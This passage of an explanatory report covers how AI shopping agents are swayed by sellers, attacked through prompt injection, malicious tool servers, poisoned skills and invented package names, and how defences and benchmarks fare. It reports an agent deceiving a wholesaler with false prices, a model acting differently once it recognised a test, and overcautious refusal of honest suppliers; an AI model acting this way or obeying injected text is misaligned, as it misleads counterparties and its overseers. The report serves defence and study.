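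These episodes can't be used to estimate how often current agents fail, because the models are old, Anthropic had added no special defences, and many of the customers were trying to cause trouble. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations in the newsroom had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so it lost track of its goals. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made them too eager to please. Either problem would make an agent easier to fool, but an agent that was harder to persuade would still need some way to tell real board minutes from forged ones.

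### How a page moves an agent's choice

Sellers can influence an agent without forging anything. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at a screenshot and picked a product for a typical person. The researchers ran 500 scenarios for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each scenario, they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. This let them separate the effect of each feature from the quality of the product.

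They then fitted a model in which each feature adds an amount β to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of the agent choosing it by *e*^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a β of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The table shows the effect on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the top row of the page follow from the researchers' reported coefficients.

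| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The effect of position is the hardest to defend, because position carried no information about the product in this experiment. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain data list instead of a screenshot.

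Favouring an "Overall Pick" is more sensible, if a marketplace awards the label on merit. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label offset a price increase of 138%. When the researchers also told the agents to prioritise price, the label influenced their choices much less. But the label's value depends on who awarded it, and a fake shop can print the same words on its own page.

The wording of a product's description can also affect what AI agents buy. The researchers gave a second AI agent the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after it. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised the share of an iPhone cover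 by 23.6 points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a model would pay for a product because of one added sentence. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. When prices were equal, six of the sentences each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, yet the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If these results for headphones and coffee machines carried over to handbags, the sentence with the largest effect would be worth about £59 on the £275 handbag.

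One of the largest effects came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other, which mean the same thing. Other sentences made new claims, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers". Buecheler and colleagues point out that responding to these claims isn't necessarily irrational, because they would be useful if true. But the models had no way to check them.

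Most of these models are now old. In a December 2025 revision, Allouah and colleagues report that position bias persists but varies between providers and versions. The same team's poster, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and gives the direction of the effects but not their size. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied 7,000 sessions with five models. They found that agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though the effect was smaller than in people.

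*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) seems to be the closest test on models from 2026, though it covers software tools instead of goods. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini read two listings and had to pick one. Adding four kinds of praise at once, such as calling a tool "world-class", raised its share of picks by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable specification did only about as well as a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was 72 points higher than the second's.

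Praise even made nano more likely to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. For a task with a 300 MB file, it picked a tool with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise in that tool's listing, and in 80% with it. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. In an earlier, exploratory test, sales text also worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though less than on the other four models. Wang calls the main results provisional. They cover only two small models, so they don't show how a large model would choose a product such as a handbag.

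### How pages get into AI answers

All these experiments gave the agent its listings. On the open web, the agent first has to find a seller's page. An AI search tool typically turns a question into search queries, opens some of the pages an index returns, and writes an answer from a few passages, with links to them. A page is more likely to appear in the answer if it matches the queries and contains a short passage that answers the question. Designing pages to do this is called generative engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless, such as giving a bag's dimensions in text instead of in a photograph.

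A seller can deceive an AI search tool by planting the same claim on several pages that look unrelated, such as a forum thread, a list of the best handbags and a small review site. The tool may then cite three sources for one sales pitch. Operators of fake shops can get into the results with even less effort by copying text that a real retailer has already written.

Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written pages made commercial AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing products. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Each seller has a reason to publish such pages, although all sellers would be better off if nobody did. Sellers can already find guidance, such as the University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, which recommends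 testing several models because the effects vary between them.

Seeding favourable pages makes every page of that kind weaker evidence, including the honest ones. If fraudulent shops seed more pages than honest shops do, a sudden increase in favourable pages should even count as evidence that a shop is dishonest.

### Remedies

A seller can sign the catalogue it sends to shopping agents. The signature shows only that the prices and descriptions came from the seller, but it makes it harder for the seller to deny having written them, which may help in a dispute.

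Such a feed can also put facts into separate fields and leave out the praise. Wang tested cases where the weaker tool's numerical limit was too small and its listing contained praise. Nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with ordinary prose and 88% with fields alone. About two thirds of the improvement came from the format, and the rest from removing the sales text. For mini, only removing the sales text helped. This is an easy and fairly convincing remedy for praise, but it doesn't stop a seller from entering false facts, such as listing a plastic bag's material as "leather".

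An agent can get some of the missing independence by checking credentials with their issuer. For the leather certificate, the agent should look up the testing laboratory on its own and ask whether the laboratory issued that certificate for that product. It shouldn't follow a link in the document, because a forger can build a page that confirms the forged certificate.

The issuer may also have a reason to please the seller, who often pays for the test. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a system in which auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's pollution was within the limit. An agent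 should therefore give more weight to a certificate if the seller couldn't choose the inspector.

To confirm a message through a second channel, an agent contacts the supposed author using contact details it already had. If the supplier of the £20,000 machine parts seems to have sent new bank details, the company's agent should call the number in an earlier contract, not the one on the new invoice. By the earlier formula, a perfect check on that deal could be worth up to about £950, so a phone call is easily worthwhile. In the newsroom, Claudius could have asked a known contact at Andon Labs whether the board had really met. Asking Cash didn't count as using a second channel, because Cash knew only what Claudius had passed on.

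National Trading Standards advises shoppers to check a website with a scam checker such as Ask Silver's. An agent could do the same, although a new fake shop may not be in any database yet. Ask Silver uses data from Google and the Financial Conduct Authority as well as its own, so another checker that uses the same data doesn't give a fully independent second opinion.

Keeping data apart from instructions helps defend against prompt injection. A warning in the prompt isn't enough. In Wang's exploratory test, telling models that some tools were commercial partners reduced the effect of sales text in only one of five models.

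A stronger approach is to limit what outside text can affect. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads web pages and messages, but it can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each value may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

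A similar separation would have helped Claudius. If the shop's owners alone could change its pricing policy, through an account that customers couldn't write to, Long's PDF would have been just another message from a customer. But separation doesn't protect the agent from false beliefs. CaMeL could stop a hidden line in the handbag's description from making the agent send the household's address to a stranger, but if the description called a plastic bag "leather", CaMeL would still pass that on.

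## Services the agent depends on while it transacts

The household's agent uses third-party software for all its checks on the shop selling the £275 handbag. It finds reviews through a search index, writes to the testing laboratory with an email tool, and pays through a payment provider. A dishonest service, or an honest one that a criminal has broken into, can do more damage than a dishonest shop because it can spoil every purchase rather than just one, and hide that it has done so. For example, if a search tool sends one order in twenty to fake shops, the household will probably blame the shops rather than the tool.

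A bad service also weakens evidence that looks independent. Five independent favourable pages raised the odds that the shop was honest from 1 to 1 to 32 to 1. Suppose the agent found all five through one search tool, and there is a 5% chance that the tool is corrupt and would show five favourable pages about any shop. The probability of seeing the pages is then:

- 0.95 × 0.8⁵ + 0.05, or about 0.36, if the shop is honest
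- 0.95 × 0.4⁵ + 0.05, or about 0.06, if it is fraudulent

The odds fall to about 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, which is slightly too low for the agent to buy the bag. If a corrupt tool would show ten favourable pages, finding ten would leave the odds at only 3 to 1, because so much praise would suggest that the tool is corrupt. The agent would do better to get one answer without going through that tool.

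### The services behind one purchase

| Service | Harm it could do | What the agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Leave out honest shops or put a fake one first | An ordinary page of results |
| Tool server, which gives the agent abilities such as sending email | Copy private messages, or report that a forged certificate is genuine | "Sent" or "confirmed" |
| Add-on skill, a set of written instructions for a task, sometimes with programs | Make the agent skip a check or hand over a password | A sensible-looking list of steps |
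| Software package, code that other programs build on | Steal passwords and keys from the computer | A program that works |
| Payment provider | Pay the wrong account, or report a failure so that the agent pays twice | A receipt or an error message |

A failure in one part of the system can also cause harm in another, and Mao and colleagues describe twelve ways this can happen. For example, a malicious add-on could empty the agent's wallet even if the payment system worked correctly.

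### An email tool that changed

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, was a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Fifteen versions worked as described, but the next one also sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Agents couldn't notice, because their emails still arrived and the tool still reported success.

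The developer had copied Postmark's code and used its name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Anyone who started from the list of official tools on Postmark's website would have avoided the fake. Looking up the developer would have helped less because, according to Koi, he used his real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects.

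The developer built up his record of fifteen good versions in only about two days. He first uploaded the package on 15 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), and The Hacker News (2025) dates the altered version to 17 September.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% of them were in active use. The estimate is probably too high, because The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and people may not have made many of those. Eriksen (2026) reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a new npm package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from automatic copying and security scans. If each of the sixteen or so versions attracted as many,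 machines would account for 960 to 1,600 of the total.

Even a few victims could lose a lot, because the stolen emails could include invoices and password resets. A thief who reads the invoice for the £20,000 machine parts knows whom to impersonate and when to send false bank details.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running AI agents, and ClawHub is the public registry where its users get skills. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and the like. Their documentation listed an extra program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

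The campaign was easy to run. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills rank above legitimate ones. By 5 February 2026 another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Two later studies examined ClawHub after it had grown much larger. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed malicious skills by combining automated analysis with test runs and manual review. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the registry's own automated verdicts.

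| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share fell sharply, mostly because the registry grew more than twentyfold. It is harder to tell whether the number of malicious skills fell, because the methods differ and Koc and colleagues say they aren't estimating how common such skills are. Koi sells protection against malicious software, so it has an interest in high figures, while the lead author of the last study works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which has an interest in low ones. All four rows are counts of skills and don't show how many victims there were.

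### Package names that models invent

An agent can also ask for software that doesn't exist, because language models sometimes make up package names when they write code. A criminal who notices one of these names can publish malware under it and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. About six months later, people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. That is a low rate, and some of the names may have been registered by researchers to protect them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

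Eriksen described how one invented package name spread. In October 2025 somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a public project, and at least two of them contained a command to install a package that had never existed. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the command appeared in 237 projects. Eriksen then registered the name himself and published an empty package. It kept getting one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the skills' instructions, though download figures don't identify who downloaded it.

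Agents invent the names of skills too. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested eight agent set-ups, all with web search. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skill names the agents recommended were invented. This isn't comparable with Churilov's figure, which counts every mention. Web search didn't solve the problem because many of the names referred to real products or abilities, so a search found plenty of pages even though no such skill existed. When the researchers asked a model whether a name was real, its answers were about as accurate as random guesses.

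Looking names up in the registry itself works much better, reducing the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2% in Yuan and colleagues' tests. However, even the best-defended agent found the right skill only about one time in six. The check also stops working once a criminal has registered the name, because the name then exists. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to real packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

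### Why approval at installation is weak

Many systems ask the user once, when a service is installed, and then let the agent use it freely. A user of postmark-mcp could have read all the code of version 15 and rightly approved it, and the next version would still have stolen the emails. A tool that runs on its supplier's computers can change without the user installing anything. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change a skill's behaviour after Amazon had approved it.

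The service's description is another weakness, because an agent may treat it as instructions (a form of prompt injection). A tool server supplies this text to explain what each tool does and when to use it. The user may never see it, and Yuan and colleagues note that approval prompts often show only a skill's name.

Permissions also combine in ways nobody approved. Suppose the household has installed four services that can read private information, such as email and past orders, and five that can send data to the outside world. The user made nine decisions, each reasonable, but private information could now leave by 4 × 5 = 20 routes. A tenth service that can send data would add four more. Skills are worse because they have no separate permissions. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a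 malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

### Defences

Pinning means telling the agent's software to use one exact version of a package, usually with a hash of its contents, until somebody approves a newer one. Users who had pinned version 15 of postmark-mcp would have been safe. So would users who waited two weeks before accepting any update, because Koi's report came out eight days after the altered version, on 25 September according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and it also delays security fixes. Pinning can't help with a skill that was malicious from the start, or with a tool that runs on the supplier's computers.

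With signed releases, an agent that knew Postmark's real key could have rejected the impostor's package. But a signature shows only where software came from, and the developer of postmark-mcp could have used his own key to sign the version that stole emails. Signing was still a proposal on ClawHub when Koc and colleagues wrote.

A registry can also review software before listing it. ClawHub runs three scanners on skills: one looks for known malware, one for suspicious patterns in code and text, and one for risky instructions and permissions. Koc and colleagues found that the scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and only 0.69% of all skills were flagged by all three. The scanners disagree partly because they are designed to look for different things, so a registry that relied on only one would miss much of what the others flag. The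 scanner for risky instructions flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 6.8% of those it rated malicious, while the malware scanner flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones.

Even a good scanner raises too many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. It caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alerts were correct, which implies that it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. At those rates, scanning their full collection, which includes 627 confirmed malicious skills, would raise about 16,000 alerts. Only about one in 27 would be correct, and people would have to sort through the rest. A malicious skill may also reappear after it is removed, because *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attackers publish copies under new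 names and authors.

Least privilege means giving each service only the access it needs. The household's email tool might be allowed to write only to a short list of addresses, enforced by the email provider. The provider would then block a hidden copy to a stranger, even if the tool's code tried to send one. This is probably the most useful of these defences, because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad service beforehand. However, a service can still misuse the access it has. For example, a price-comparison tool with no access to passwords can still recommend the wrong shop.

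Monitoring means checking for harm while the service is in use. Koi found the altered email tool because its software detected a change in the tool's behaviour. A household could get some of the same protection by comparing the recipients in the email provider's log with those the agent specified. The log has to come from someone other than the tool's developer, and the comparison will reveal the theft only after the first emails have been stolen. Someone also has to act on the alert. The developer deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove the copies people had installed.

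### Is this just ordinary software risk?

Most of the attacks found so far resemble the malicious packages that security engineers have dealt with for years. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting, largely from a few big campaigns. An ordinary program that used postmark-mcp would have leaked its emails in the same way, and the old remedies would have protected it equally well.

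A tool can redirect an agent by prompt injection, through text in its description or results, even if it contains no malicious code. Ordinary programs are less exposed to this because they normally treat what a package returns as data.

A skill's written instructions are part of the software, so a scanner that reads only code can miss an attack. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions include a compulsory "backup" step. The step looks routine, and the program it runs uploads whatever file it is given, as many legitimate programs do. A reviewer can see that the skill sends the user's presentations to a stranger only by reading the instructions and the code together.

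A model may also choose the software, and its mistakes are more predictable than a person's typing errors. In repeated tests by Yuan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented skill name 7.8 times out of 10. A criminal can find that name by asking the same model the victims use.

*MalSkillBench* notes that an agent can mistake theft for progress, because a malicious skill runs while the agent is trying to finish a job. If a tool for comparing handbag prices requests the household's email password, a person might question it, but an agent halfway through the purchase may treat the request as one more login step.

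## How well agents judge counterparties on their own

Most of the protections described so far rely on a third party, such as a brand that signs a credential or a laboratory that confirms a certificate. A sceptic could argue that only a naive buyer needs so much help. An experienced handbag buyer notices when the price is too low or the shop evades a question about the lining, and buys elsewhere. Language models have read far more about fraud than that buyer has, and they can read a whole website in seconds. On this view, the agents that accepted forged board minutes, or gave their supplier prices to a GLM-5 rival that claimed to be Claude, weren't good enough yet.

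If the sceptic is right, newer models should lose less money to dishonest sellers even without new outside evidence. Results from two simulated markets partly support this.

### A year of buying from wholesalers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

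Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or switching to a worse deal once the agent is interested. Even honest suppliers try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries can arrive late, and a supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business. Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real vending machines.

GPT-5.1 judged its suppliers badly. It had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", according to Andon Labs documentation quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In one case it paid a supplier before receiving the order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed. It also paid $2.40 a can for soda, while Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 in a later run. A more careful buyer could have waited for the specification and asked other wholesalers for their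 prices, so these mistakes support the sceptic.

Newer models haven't always been better at judging counterparties. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a "membership", which is more than most models have left at the end of the year, so the ratio isn't high just because Opus 4.7 lost very little.

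Longer reasoning seems to have made Opus 4.8 worse. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", though still not as well as Opus 4.7. At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning text, so it filled its context window sooner and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. The agent could take notes, but it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping files. Ordinary software could keep a list of suppliers that had cheated the agent. However, Andon Labs compared overall performance at the two settings, so poor memory may not explain the money lost to fraud.

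Overall scores have risen quickly, as these averages from Andon Labs and its September 2026 post show.

| Developer | Successive models and their mean final balance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,619; GPT-6 Astra, $15,515; GPT-6 Sol, $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, $8,018; Opus 4.7, $10,937; Opus 5, $11,182; Opus 5.5, $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, $35; Grok 4.5, $3,887; Grok 4.6, $9,047; Grok 4.7, $10,537 |

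Opus 5's $11,182 was a record when TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) appeared in August. TechRepublic attributes it to the competitive version of the test, but Andon Labs' own table lists it under the solo one. Opus 4.7 averaged only $245 less, and Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two models, so Opus 5 may not have been better. Even GPT-6 Astra earned only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, a figure cited by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

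These balances reflect more than how well an agent judges suppliers. Opus 4.8 also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. An agent can also raise its balance by treating customers badly. In six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54, according to TechRepublic, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. An agent could lose $600 to a fraudulent wholesaler, save $600 by ignoring complaints, and end with the same balance as an agent that did neither. The amount of money sent to fraudulent wholesalers is a much better measure, and Opus 4.8 did worse on it than Opus 4.7.

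### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three dishes or services and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one of them.

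The researchers scored each purchase by what the order was worth to the customer minus the price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price, and any other order was worth nothing. At the average price, the customer therefore gained as much from a suitable order as they lost from an unsuitable one. By Coleman's formula, an agent should buy at that price if it is more than 50% sure the order is suitable, compared with 87% for the £275 handbag.

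When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so these models could question sellers and choose well among good candidates. They did less well when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

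The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They tried five kinds:

- invented credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide
- invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings that nearby competitors might cause food poisoning
- a prompt injection that told agents always to choose this business
- a stronger prompt injection that announced an emergency and described competitors as closed by health inspectors or under investigation by the FBI

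Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, and manipulative businesses typically received, on average, less than one of three possible payments. The stronger prompt injection worked better against Gemini in the restaurant market, where these businesses received an average of 1.6 payments. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments. Invented credentials and popularity also worked well on the two smaller models.

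This is probably the sceptic's best evidence, because the stronger models resisted without outside help. But the manipulation was crude, and much of it was in capital letters. An agent could also ignore the Michelin claim without knowing whether it was true, because the customer had asked only for certain dishes and features and a low price. The household's agent would have to judge whether the £275 handbag is genuine, because it would be buying the bag for that reason. The simulation also ended at payment, so it never tested whether an agent could recognise a business that takes the money and delivers nothing.

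All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely accepted the third. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation very well, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A fraudster can easily exploit this by replying instantly, since they don't have to check their stock. Ordinary software could remove most of the advantage by holding offers until several have arrived and then showing them in random order.

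Current models may compare offers better than the models in the study, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That improvement can't be assumed, because Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst at waiting.

An experienced buyer is also willing to leave without buying. In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark that tests this and other shopping skills. Twenty-two models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. In each task, the model had to talk with a customer to find out what they needed, then recommend a product, or recommend none if nothing was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of those failures still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all runs, a model bought something unsuitable or bought without learning enough.

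Visa sells services for AI shopping, so it benefits if people think agents need more support. Its benchmark also doesn't measure how well agents spot fraud, because the tasks are about understanding the customer and don't yet include checkout or payment. But a model that buys a television before finding out the customer's budget may also buy before checking the shop.

### The cost of false alarms

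An agent that refuses every deal avoids fraud but is useless. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have been too suspicious in this way. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a post by Andon Labs about the model's year in Vending-Bench 2. Fable 5.2 knew that it was in a test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that its trading partners were fake and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

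The model had some reason to be suspicious, since Andon Labs' public description of the test mentions suppliers that cheat. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently with real wholesalers. Still, small orders are expensive for any buyer whose suppliers turn out to be honest.

Because most sellers are honest, many of an agent's suspicions can be false alarms, as with the scanners' alerts about rare malicious skills. Suppose 2% of online shops are fake, and an agent's check is right 95% of the time for both fake and honest shops. Out of 10,000 shops, 200 are fake and 9,800 are honest. The check would correctly flag 190 fake shops and wrongly flag 490 honest ones.

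| | Fake | Honest | Total | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 190 | 490 | 680 | 27.9% |
| Passed | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 | 0.1% |

Only about 28% of the flagged shops are fake, because honest shops are so much more common that the 5% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of fake shops that are caught. A pass is much more reliable, since only about one in 930 shops that pass is fake. If 20% of the shops were fake, as might be true among those offering a suspicious discount, 83% of the flagged shops and 1.3% of those that passed would be fake.

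Whether the agent should buy from a flagged shop depends on the deal. If 2% of shops are fake, a flagged shop still has a probability of about 0.72 of being honest. That is below the 0.87 needed for the £275 handbag, so the agent should refuse. But a request for data that costs 1p and is worth 3p needs a probability of only 0.33, so the agent should ignore the flag and pay.

For the handbag, the check is worth using despite its false alarms if it costs less than about £3.27 per purchase. If an agent bought one handbag from each of the 10,000 shops, refusing the flagged ones would prevent 190 losses of £275, or £52,250 in total. It would also give up a £40 saving at 490 honest shops, or £19,600. The net benefit would be £32,650 across the 10,000 purchases.

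The 490 honest shops would be much worse off. People make different mistakes when they judge shops, so a shop that one customer distrusts can still sell to another. If most agents run on the same few models, they may all reject the same shops, and the owners may never find out why.

Outside evidence could let the agent buy from many of these shops. The odds that a flagged shop is honest are 490 to 190, or about 2.6 to 1. Suppose the agent asks for evidence that 80% of honest shops can provide but only 10% of fraudulent ones can, such as the brand's confirmation that the shop may sell its bags. If those percentages also hold for flagged shops, a confirmation multiplies the odds by eight, to about 21 to 1. That is a probability of 0.95, which is high enough for the agent to buy.

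### Sellers with the same model

The 0.1% figure is based on a fraudster who publishes a page without testing it first. If the household's agent uses a publicly available model, the fraudster can run the same model on a draft, see whether it flags the page, and try again if it does.

Suppose each new draft has an independent 5% chance of passing. A fraudster then needs 20 drafts on average, and 59 drafts give a 95% chance that at least one passes. A language model can write them in minutes. The next table shows the effect on the same 10,000 shops if honest sellers don't change their behavior.

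| Fake shops that test drafts until one passes | Fake shops that pass | Honest shops that pass | Share of passed shops that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,310 | 0.1% |
| Half | 105 | 9,310 | 1.1% |
| All | 200 | 9,310 | 2.1% |

If half the fake shops do this, a shop that passes is ten times as likely to be fake as before. If they all do, every flagged shop is honest, so the share of fakes among the shops that pass is higher than the original 2%, and a pass is slightly worse than no check.

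Adding a second model doesn't help much. If the two models make independent mistakes, a fraudster needs 400 drafts on average to get past both, which costs £4 at an assumed 1p per draft. Nearly 10% of honest shops would fail at least one check. Keeping the check secret or changing it often would help more, though a fraudster can still ask a shopping assistant about his site and see whether it recommends him.

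In practice, drafts aren't independent, and some shops may have a feature that no rewriting can hide. Rewriting the page doesn't change the age of a three-day-old domain, and it doesn't give a fraudster a carrier's delivery record or the brand's confirmation. Testing drafts against the buyer's model therefore defeats the checks on text that the seller controls but leaves the others largely intact.

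Rising capability helps dishonest parties as well as the agents that judge them. In one run, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then falsely told a competing wholesaler that it was already paying the lower prices. It claimed to pay $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, for example, and the wholesaler matched the prices it gave. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an earlier distributor's prices.

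The deceived supplier was part of the simulation, so this doesn't show how often a current model would believe such a claim. But even a better reader would have found little in the email to suggest deception. One dollar is a plausible price for a soda, and an honest buyer with a cheaper supplier could have written the same sentence. To check the claim, the supplier would have had to ask for an invoice and confirm it with the company that issued it.

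As with the shop's polished photographs, the strength of such a message as evidence depends on the ratio between how likely an honest party is to send it and how likely a dishonest one is. Stronger models estimate this ratio more accurately, but no model can get more evidence from the same text than the true ratio provides. Better models also help dishonest sellers imitate honest ones, which pushes the ratio towards 1. If the imitation becomes perfect, the ratio is 1, and even a perfect judge is left with the odds it had before reading the message.

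Fraudsters' imitation is rarely perfect. Someone who runs a hundred fake shops has to keep a hundred stories consistent, and an agent that asks detailed questions and compares the answers might catch contradictions that a person would miss. Good judgement should therefore keep some value for a long time, especially against lazy fraudsters, who may well be the majority. But relying on judgement alone is unsafe against more careful fraudsters, and a buyer can't tell beforehand which kind it is facing.

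### What better judgement can replace

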